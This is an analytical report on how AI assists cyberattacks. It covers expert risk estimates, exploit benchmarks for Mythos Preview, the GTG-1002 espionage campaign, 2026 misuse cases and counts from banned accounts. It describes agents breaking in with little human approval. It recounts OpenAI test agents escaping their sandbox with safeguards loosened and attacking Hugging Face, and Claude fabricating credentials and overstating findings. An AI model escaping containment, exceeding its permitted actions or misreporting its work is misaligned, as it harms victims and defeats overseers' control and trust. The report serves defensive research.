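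For the other eight kinds of attack, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five different experts. The researchers could compare these with human estimates only for ransomware. There, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The probabilities matter most for finding bottlenecks, because the estimates for individual stages are probabilities. One human expert also checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

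The human experts were not always consistent either. One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### Which stages gained most

The study's summary lists three tactics that AI helped more than the other eleven: initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (damaging or disrupting the victim's systems, for example by encrypting files for ransom). The more detailed results add lateral movement (moving from machine to machine) and privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions). The pattern was not consistent across the nine kinds of attack. Initial access was one of the most important gains in many of them, but its probability of success fell in some.

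At least part of that fall may come from the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculated an average from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value, counting the best guess four times. If the three values are 1, 2 and 9, the average is (1 + 8 + 9) / 6 = 3. If the highest value drops to 3 and the other two stay the same, the average drops to 2. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges for attackers with AI than the ranges for attackers without it, which made AI seem to hinder attackers even where the best guess had hardly changed. The researchers suspect that this also happened with the probabilities for initial access. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

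Some tactics were also unlikely to make the list because Murray and colleagues sometimes set their success rate to 100%, which left no room for improvement. They did this for reconnaissance, preparation and avoiding detection, because the effects of these tactics already showed up elsewhere in the model. As a result, some of SaferAI's risk models don't include a separate estimate for avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra did comparatively badly in Irregular's tests. AISI's ranges also don't penalise an AI model for being noticed.

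### Why a range and a panel can disagree

The stage that AI helps most is not necessarily the one that still limits an attack. This invented example uses three of the stages the experts considered.

| Stage | Success without AI | Success with AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3-fold |
| Execution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2-fold |
| Lateral movement | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5-fold |
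| Whole attack | 1% | 5.4% | 5.4-fold |

SaferAI's ranking and results from a cyber range can both be correct even if they point to different stages, because the ranking is about how much AI improves each stage and a range measures how often the model succeeds now. An expert asked where AI helps most would rightly name initial access. Someone who recorded how far the AI-assisted attacks got would still find the lowest success rate at lateral movement, which stops 85% of the attacks that reach it.

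Differences between the scenarios widen the gap. The Last Ones doesn't test initial access because the model starts with a connection to the network. A model can therefore fail only at later steps, which are mostly work inside the network, such as stealing credentials, moving between machines and getting the data out. The range also ends with stolen data, while the ransomware attack that the experts considered ends with encrypted files. Impact could therefore rank high in SaferAI's results but play no part in the range.

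The two methods also count repeated steps differently. If an attacker has to move between machines five times, SaferAI asks for a single probability that covers all five moves, while a cyber range records each move separately. Each move then looks easier than the tactic as a whole, as happens with any stage that is split into steps.

SaferAI based its view of current AI on models available in October 2025. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts' reasons included that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits and that success rates would rise once it could. If that reasoning was right, the bottleneck would move as models improved, and a ranking from 2025 may not fit the models that AISI tested a year later.

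The most important difference for human-AI teams is that SaferAI's experts imagined criminals or state agencies using AI as a tool, with people free to take over wherever the AI was weak, while AISI tested models alone. If a model can't get past a certain step but the criminals using it find that step routine, the range will show a bottleneck that the team doesn't have. The range could also miss a bottleneck that the team does have. For example, if the initial break-in depends on deceiving an employee, a person might have to do part of it or approve it, but a range that begins inside the network leaves out the break-in.

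Researchers could test this directly by having people of different skill levels attempt the same range with and without the model, recording where each attempt stopped and who did each step. If the bottleneck moved when a novice replaced an expert, the human partner would partly explain where it occurs. If every team stopped where the model stops on its own, people would add little at that step. Neither AISI's completion counts nor SaferAI's estimates can distinguish these cases, since AISI tested the model without a human partner and SaferAI relied on experts to imagine one.

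## Claude Mythos Preview and exploit development

An exploit attacks software through a flaw, called a vulnerability. SaferAI's simulated experts assumed in 2025 that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could write them. The company did not release the model generally. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them fix their own software before attackers had anything similar.

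Exploit work involves several skilled jobs, and any of them can be the bottleneck. Someone has to find a flaw and then prove that an attacker could use it. Defenders also have to triage flaws, which means judging which ones are real and urgent, and get them fixed.

### Proving that a flaw can be used

A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but an attacker usually wants to run their own code on the machine, and many crashes never lead to that. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on two new tests of this harder task. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component and checks 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in many programs and allows two hours for each. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*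 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser.

| Test | Successes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Successes, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox (several hundred attempts) | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |

Every model in the ExploitBench comparison could trigger the flaws, so the difference lay in what the models could do next.

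All three tests started from known flaws, so they provide little evidence about finding new ones. In the Firefox experiment and ExploitGym, the testers also switched off protections that a real attacker would face. ExploitBench left the standard protections on, so its result is the most informative of the three. The model may have relied on memory for some of its successes, since Carlini and colleagues noticed that when it worked on another set of old flaws, it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to exploit them.

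Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers without formal security training who left the model working overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. If this is typical, exploit development no longer holds back people without that training. But nobody recorded how often the model failed, and engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most novices.

Mythos Preview's results on AISI's puzzles can't show how much of the improvement was in exploit development, because the puzzles require a model to both find and exploit a weakness.

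### How Epoch AI estimated the jump

The research group Epoch AI tried to assess the two jobs separately. For exploitation, its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so its April score was roughly what the trend predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

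The index measures more than exploit development, since it includes AISI's puzzles and its first two cyber ranges. The ranges account for part of the jump. A lead measured in months also depends on the trend chosen for comparison. According to The Decoder, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026.

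Epoch AI had no public test of flaw-finding that was still hard enough, so it counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 organisations. It found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model, and Epoch AI can't tell from these counts how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the extra searching.

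Older models were already good at finding flaws. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found many of the same flaws in the company's code but did not establish whether an attacker could use them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited networking tool, had already run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview gave them five findings. Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but it gives no test results.

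One of Anthropic's own experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of the target in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 never did. These results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploitation, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

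Epoch AI thinks much of the advantage in finding flaws may come from fewer false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose each report takes two hours to check. People would spend 20 hours per real flaw if 10% of reports were real, but about 2.2 hours if 90% were. A model that finds the same flaws as another can therefore save people a lot of work if it proves which ones matter.

### The work left to people

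Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found a little over 300 of them, including 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

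Testing fixes is hard to speed up. Cloudflare says some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw becoming public, which is impossible if it takes a day to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. When Cloudflare let the model write its own fixes, a few repaired the original flaw but broke other code.

The largest backlog is in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic used its models to search these projects, paid outside security firms to check some of the findings, and reported flaws to the maintainers. In the table, the May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of the disclosure totals on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

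| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

At 23 fixes a week, clearing the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some fixes, and some reports will turn out to be false alarms. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models.

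Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step, but part of the reporting backlog may also exist because maintainers can't fix flaws any faster. By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, yet only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without an outside check. It attributes the unreported flaws to limited capacity, but it also considers how many reports maintainers already have when deciding whom to contact, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

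People also had to correct the model's severity ratings. In an early sample of 198 reports, human reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 69% of those high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws to fix first.

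Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's totals. Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws when the detailed ledger showed only 202. Schneier also objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before a fix is widely installed would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's dashboard and ledger disagree.

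### Whether the bottleneck moved

Anthropic says that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

Mozilla's experience supports this. Its fixes rose more than tenfold, so it must have had, or been able to find, people to make them. If repair had been the bottleneck all along, finding more flaws would not have led to many more fixes. But Mythos Preview caused only part of the change. Mozilla also credits better methods of using AI models, and it was already fixing 60 to 70 bugs a month in February and March, after starting the work with Opus 4.6.

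For volunteer-run projects, the bottleneck seems mostly to have become visible. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated reports that were easy to produce but slow to dismiss. More accurate reports save them some of this work, but someone still has to write and test each fix. Companies with their own staff did much better, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Finding more flaws can therefore just lengthen the queue in organisations that can't fix them as quickly.

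### What attackers can skip

Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in developing exploits, a job that defenders can often skip. Mozilla, for example, generally assumes that a serious bug might be usable instead of building an exploit to check. Attackers do need a working exploit, and they may get only one chance to use it. They don't need a complete list of flaws, since one usable route may be enough, and they don't have to report flaws, fix them or keep the rest of the software working.

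Layered software is harder to attack. Mozilla says one serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, so attackers generally have to combine several. Suppose an attack must get through three layers, each with four usable flaws, and the attacker knows all of them (the numbers are again invented). If defenders have a 75% chance of fixing each flaw, at least one flaw remains in every layer 32% of the time. If the chance rises to 95%, that figure falls to 0.6%. Defenders can therefore gain a lot of protection without fixing everything, provided the layers are independent.

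Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Turning that information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, according to Carlini and colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos could crash Windows using 18 of 21 flaws in the system's core. It also produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, and organisations often delay installing fixes because doing so requires testing or downtime. The 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard protect only the users who have installed them.

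Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) argues that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and deliver the fixes quickly. Mozilla can probably do this because it controls both the code and the updates. A volunteer project whose code sits inside thousands of other products has much less control.

### Later models

Finding and exploiting flaws remained separate abilities in later models. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as its strongest model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic said the gap was deliberate and that it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If the gap is real, a developer can give defenders much of the help they need without helping attackers as much.

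OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half of the flaws. Developing the exploit may no longer be the bottleneck for an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model.

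Repair has changed less, partly by design. Since August, Anthropic's security product has used Mythos 5 to search customers' code and suggest fixes, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says a person must review and approve every fix before it is applied. Even a correct fix therefore has to wait for a reviewer. Cloudflare's broken fixes are a good reason for the rule, though the reviewer has to know the code well enough to notice what a fix might break.

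## The 2025 espionage campaign and the decisions people kept

Attackers have also made AI systems wait for human approval. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the attackers' accounts.

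Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work of the intrusions. People stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. Few public accounts of a real attack explain what people did at each stage.

### What people decided

| Decision people kept | What the AI did beforehand | What the AI did afterwards |
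|---|---|---|
| Which organisations to attack | Very little | Researched the targets, several at a time |
| Whether to start exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Broke in |
| Whether to use stolen credentials | Collected them and worked out what they gave access to | Moved through the network |
| Which data to take and keep | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Documented the results |

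The third decision may have been narrower than it appears in the table. Anthropic says in one passage that people authorised the use of stolen credentials in general, and in another that they did so only for particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic gives two examples of how long the AI and the people worked. The AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took the AI two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, the person's share was about 3 to 5% of the combined time. Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the total effort is higher, at 10 to 20%, presumably because people also chose targets and set up each campaign.

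### Why a small share of the work can be essential

A share of the work measures effort, but measuring how necessary a person was would require removing them from the attack and seeing how much less often it succeeded.

Suppose a campaign has five points at which the AI reports its findings, each report is right 70% of the time, and one unnoticed error ruins the campaign (the numbers are invented). Without a reviewer, the campaign succeeds 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Now suppose a person catches 90% of the errors and sends the AI back for one more try, which is again right 70% of the time. Each point then ends with a correct report 89% of the time, and the campaign succeeds 56% of the time, so a few minutes of reading more than triple the success rate. If the AI's reports were always right, the person would do the same share of the work but make no difference to the success rate.

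The share also depends on what the analyst counts. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. If people gave five approvals while the AI made 5,000 requests, and each counted once, the AI's share would be 99.9%. An AI that kept repeating a failed task would raise its share without contributing anything.

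Waiting for an approval can also delay work for far longer than the decision itself takes. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. If the AI finished a task at seven on a Friday evening and needed permission to continue, it would have waited 62 hours, until Monday morning, for a decision that took ten minutes. A study that recorded only working time would miss this delay.

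The estimate may leave out the hardest human work. Klein told CyberScoop that the most difficult part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks and passed results from one stage to the next, which people did. They built it once and used it for all the targets. If building the system took 300 hours and each of 30 targets then needed one hour of human attention, 91% of the human work would have happened before the first attack, and someone who measured only the attacks would miss it.

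Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. For a group that already had skilled hackers, AI therefore probably helped more with attacking many organisations at once than with doing more to any one of them.

### Permission and correction

The approval before exploitation looks like an authorisation gate. The AI had already written and tested the exploit when it stopped, and it carried out the break-in once it had permission, so it didn't stop for lack of ability. The attackers had also designed the system themselves, and Klein said that Claude didn't go on to the next step until a person had reviewed its results. A state-backed group has reason to want this control, since its operators would have to answer for any consequences of a break-in at a foreign government agency.

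Choosing the targets is harder to classify. A model could easily have listed important companies and agencies, but it presumably lacked the operators' knowledge of which ones their sponsor cared about. If so, the AI was limited by missing information rather than by skill, and a more capable model would have the same problem unless someone gave it that information.

Claude's clearest weakness was its unreliability. Anthropic found that it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also says the hackers reviewed the agents' work for accuracy and redirected them.

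Anyone can catch a false password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is public, or not worth stealing, takes some knowledge of the subject. This could help explain why people kept the final decision about data even though the AI had already sorted it by value.

A single stop can serve for both permission and error checking, because an operator who reads a summary before approving the next step may also notice that it is wrong. But ten minutes is not long enough to redo four hours of work, so either the operators were skilled enough to spot most errors quickly or many errors got through. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne (not the lead author of the SaferAI study), suggests that Claude's unreliability may explain why so few of the intrusions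 succeeded.

The most useful figure Anthropic has not published is how often the operators rejected or changed what the AI proposed. If they approved nearly everything, the AI stopped mostly to get permission, but if they sent back a third of the reports, the campaign depended on their corrections.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers quickly objected that they couldn't verify Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it included no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as the addresses of attacking computers) that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also said the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied, also in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing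 agreements with it.

That reply partly addresses the complaint about defence, since some organisations could look for the attackers even though the public could not. It does little to support the 80 to 90% estimate. Indicators of compromise can show that an attack took place and who else it affected, but usually not whether a person or a model decided on each step. Outsiders would need session records to determine that. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closer to the central problem when she said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was.

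Even Anthropic can see only how the group used Claude, not what the operators did by hand or with another company's model. Any such work would mean that people or other AI systems did a larger share of the campaign than Anthropic's estimate implies.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did up to 90% of the work in the campaign. An AI can do that much of the work and still get much of it wrong, which is roughly what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, treated the figure as a success rate. He asked why attackers should get what they want from these models 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

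Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more human involvement would have led to more successes. The answer depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. A hypothetical team working by hand might attack three organisations and get into 40% of them, or about one. With AI, it might attack 30 and get into 13%, or about four, so it would have more victims despite the lower success rate. Without figures for a similar group that didn't use AI, we can't tell whether GTG-1002 gained or lost by relying on Claude so heavily.

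The Stack quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. His accusation about motives doesn't help establish what happened. Lawfare accepted Anthropic's account and saw nothing odd in the attackers' reliance on open-source tools. The criticisms give good reason to treat the percentages as rough, but the description of who made which decisions is more credible. It matches Klein's fuller account, and a company exaggerating its story would have had little reason to make the attack look less autonomous than the headline did.

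### Fewer approvals in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the data being taken. That summary doesn't include the two middle approvals from GTG-1002, before exploitation and before the use of stolen credentials, though the individual cases vary more than the summary suggests.

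| Operation | What people mainly did |
|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | Adjusted the instructions behind automated work and directed parts of the intrusions |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Set general goals and left the details to the AI |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Built the automated system, used its results and took part in some intrusions |
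| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Defined what to attack, then let some of the work run unsupervised |

GTG-50020 contrasts most clearly with the 2025 campaign, GTG-1002. In one part of GTG-50020's operation, AI agents looked for flaws and exploited them in real systems without human supervision, whereas GTG-1002 had required a person's approval between those two steps. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Removing the approval step made the attacks faster, but the actor never gained access to such a model.

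GTG-10007's automated work covered organisations around the world, but its operators concentrated their hands-on efforts on victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The choice probably reflects the operators' priorities, because if the AI had needed technical help, targets elsewhere should have required at least as much human attention.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the specifics to the AI. Such an operator can approve or stop an attack but can't do much to correct it. In one breach, the attackers took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In these cases at least, the attackers didn't need expert review to succeed. But Anthropic describes the attacks it considers most notable, so operators whose unchecked AI failed would probably not appear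 among them.

Unreliable output remained a problem, but checking that had needed a person in 2025 was becoming automated. GTG-50020's process tested whether each finding gave access before adding it to the results. A lone hacktivist, GTG-50029, used AI agents to vet findings from several models. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors these checks missed, so it isn't clear that they were as good as an experienced operator's.

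Publicly available software also now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself, according to Anthropic. Klein had called building the system the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, but it stopped being a bottleneck for many attackers because other people shared their work. Tests of a model's abilities alone wouldn't have predicted this change.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so attackers didn't need those models to reduce the human role this far. But one campaign from 2025 and a selection of cases from 2026 can't show how common the newer arrangement is.

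### Where Unit 42 found people

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigates attacks from the victims' side and so doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous AI agents. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that there were more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. A person set the objective, gained access to the network and made the strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to go after the payment system. The agent did most of the work inside the network.

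In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude broke in once it had permission, so a person taking the first step doesn't show that the AI still couldn't break in. The pattern could also come from the choice of cases. Unit 42 was describing attacks in which someone gained access and then handed over to an agent, so its cases will always show a person at the first step.

The researchers could distinguish people from agents partly by speed. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. Timing is therefore good evidence of who carried out a step, but poor evidence of who decided on it. A five-minute pause could mean that an operator was reading the results before telling the agent to continue, or that the agent was waiting for a slow program.

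Calling an attack "autonomous" can obscure this difference. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a separate campaign in August and September. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) explains that human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of them. The agents may have worked autonomously within an operation, but people started the operations. The researchers couldn't match every operation to a target, so these figures don't give a success rate per operation.

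Success was much rarer in a case that Unit 42 described in July. According to IT Brew, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets with a mix of automated and manual methods. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, less than 1%, although others may have gone unnoticed. An attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort may not need a person to correct the failures.

In another often-cited case, from early September, Unit 42 estimated that AI agents completed in under ten hours an intrusion that would have taken people about two weeks. That is more than 33 times as fast if the two weeks means working around the clock, or more than eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour days. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* notes that the evidence that AI did the work came partly from the attacker, who claimed during ransom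 negotiations to have used advanced models. Investigators also found independent signs, including several agents working in parallel. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, points out that Unit 42 had to correct its first version, which had called the intrusion a ransomware attack. Unit 42 credits the speed to the attacker's skill with AI agents, so its figure does not show what a novice could do.

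### The intrusion nobody ordered

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an attacker had broken into part of its internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, which could show that agents had carried out the attack but not whether someone had told them to. It didn't know which model was responsible or who was behind the attack.

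Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards turned off. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents got out of the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test tasks, and it calls their actions unintended. People made none of the four decisions that GTG-1002's operators had kept. No one chose Hugging Face as a target, approved the break-in or decided what data to take.

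In the TechRadar opinion piece *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro is therefore right that no operator was deciding what to try next. He also argues that OpenAI remained responsible, because it had built the system, loosened its safeguards and failed to contain it. People had set the tasks and supplied the computing power, and they could have stopped the tests. In late June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected activity by agents in the same research environment, and staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop. After a more serious problem in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and added protections. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

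The incident is strong evidence that an intrusion into a real company does not technically require human approval, which tests on undefended simulated networks could not settle. The agents succeeded despite many failed attempts. Several of them worked over a number of days and shared what they found, so one failure did not end the attack.

The incident is weaker evidence about what criminals could do. The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents ran on OpenAI's computers without the protections applied to customers' requests. The agents were also trying to solve a test, so they did not need to sell stolen data, negotiate a ransom or avoid arrest. An attacker who wanted money would also have to do those things, and the incident provides no evidence about whether an AI could do them without a person.

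## What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's hand-picked misuse cases can't show what attackers usually do with AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, came closer by counting what 832 accounts had used Claude for. Anthropic, where all three work, had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it to move through a network after breaking in. That step may have been the bottleneck because AI couldn't yet do it, but the counts also fit several other explanations.

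### From accounts to observations

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the tactics and techniques described in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This yielded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique).

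That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique was probably counted once per account. If so, someone who asked for help with a technique 500 times counts the same as someone who asked once. The counts also don't show whether the help worked.

These 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned during the year. The researchers kept the ones with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily.

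### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion (avoiding detection) | 84.4% |
| Malware development | 67.3% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations. Together with impact, exfiltration (getting data out) and privilege escalation, it came to 8.7%, less than defence evasion alone.

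Some of this gap comes from how ATT&CK is organised. It listed 64 defence evasion techniques across its company-network and mobile versions, far more than for lateral movement, so an account had many more ways to count under defence evasion. Someone who asked for hard-to-detect malware could also count under both malware development and defence evasion. In April 2026, MITRE split the company-network version of defence evasion, the study's largest category, into separate tactics for stealth and defence impairment.

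The categories can't explain the whole difference, though. In ATT&CK, malware development is a single sub-technique and lateral movement is an entire tactic, yet 560 accounts used AI for malware development and only 54 for lateral movement.

### Why few attackers used AI for lateral movement

Claude may have been bad at moving through victims' networks without a system built around it. It did this work for GTG-1002 in 2025, and Anthropic describes it doing so again for the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, so it could do at least some of the work for attackers who had built such a system. Most of the people behind the 832 accounts probably had nothing comparable, and Claude may well have failed for them.

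Refusals would produce a low count even if the model were capable. The size of this effect depends on whether a refused request counts as an observation, which Guru and colleagues don't specify. If it does, refusals lower the count only by discouraging people from asking again. A gap caused by refusals is evidence about Anthropic's safeguards rather than about what AI can do.

People may also have had the skill or the tools already, and so not needed help. Ready-made tools are a weak explanation. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), by the American telecoms company Verizon, used an earlier version of the same data. It found that the median technique in AI-assisted malware work already had 55 known examples of malware that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. If existing tools made people stop asking for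 AI's help, malware development should have been rare too. Skill is a better explanation, since an experienced intruder may find it quicker to move through a network by hand.

Another possibility is that few attackers got far enough to need AI for lateral movement. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers use AI, 100 of them get into a network, and 65 of those use AI for lateral movement. Those 65 are 6.5% of all the attackers but 65% of those who got in. The bottleneck would then be getting in, which is an earlier stage than the low count suggests. This must explain part of the real gap, because attackers can't move through a network until they get into it. Even GTG-1002, which had state backing, got into only a handful of about 30 targets. Some of the 832 may not have been trying to break in, since people who write malware to sell leave the intrusion to their customers.

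Finally, Anthropic may have missed the activity. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, it could see only what people did with Claude. Commands for moving through a network can also resemble an administrator's everyday work, which makes them harder to recognise than malware. Bans also distort the count, because an account banned in its first week for writing malware has no record of what the person would have done after breaking in.

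Each explanation predicts something different, so further data could separate them.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | Outcome of each attempt, by tactic | Many attempts at lateral movement but few successes |
| The model refuses | Refused and blocked requests, by tactic | A much higher refusal rate for lateral movement than for malware |
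| People don't need help | Victims' records of attacks in which AI helped earlier | People moved through the network by hand without difficulty |
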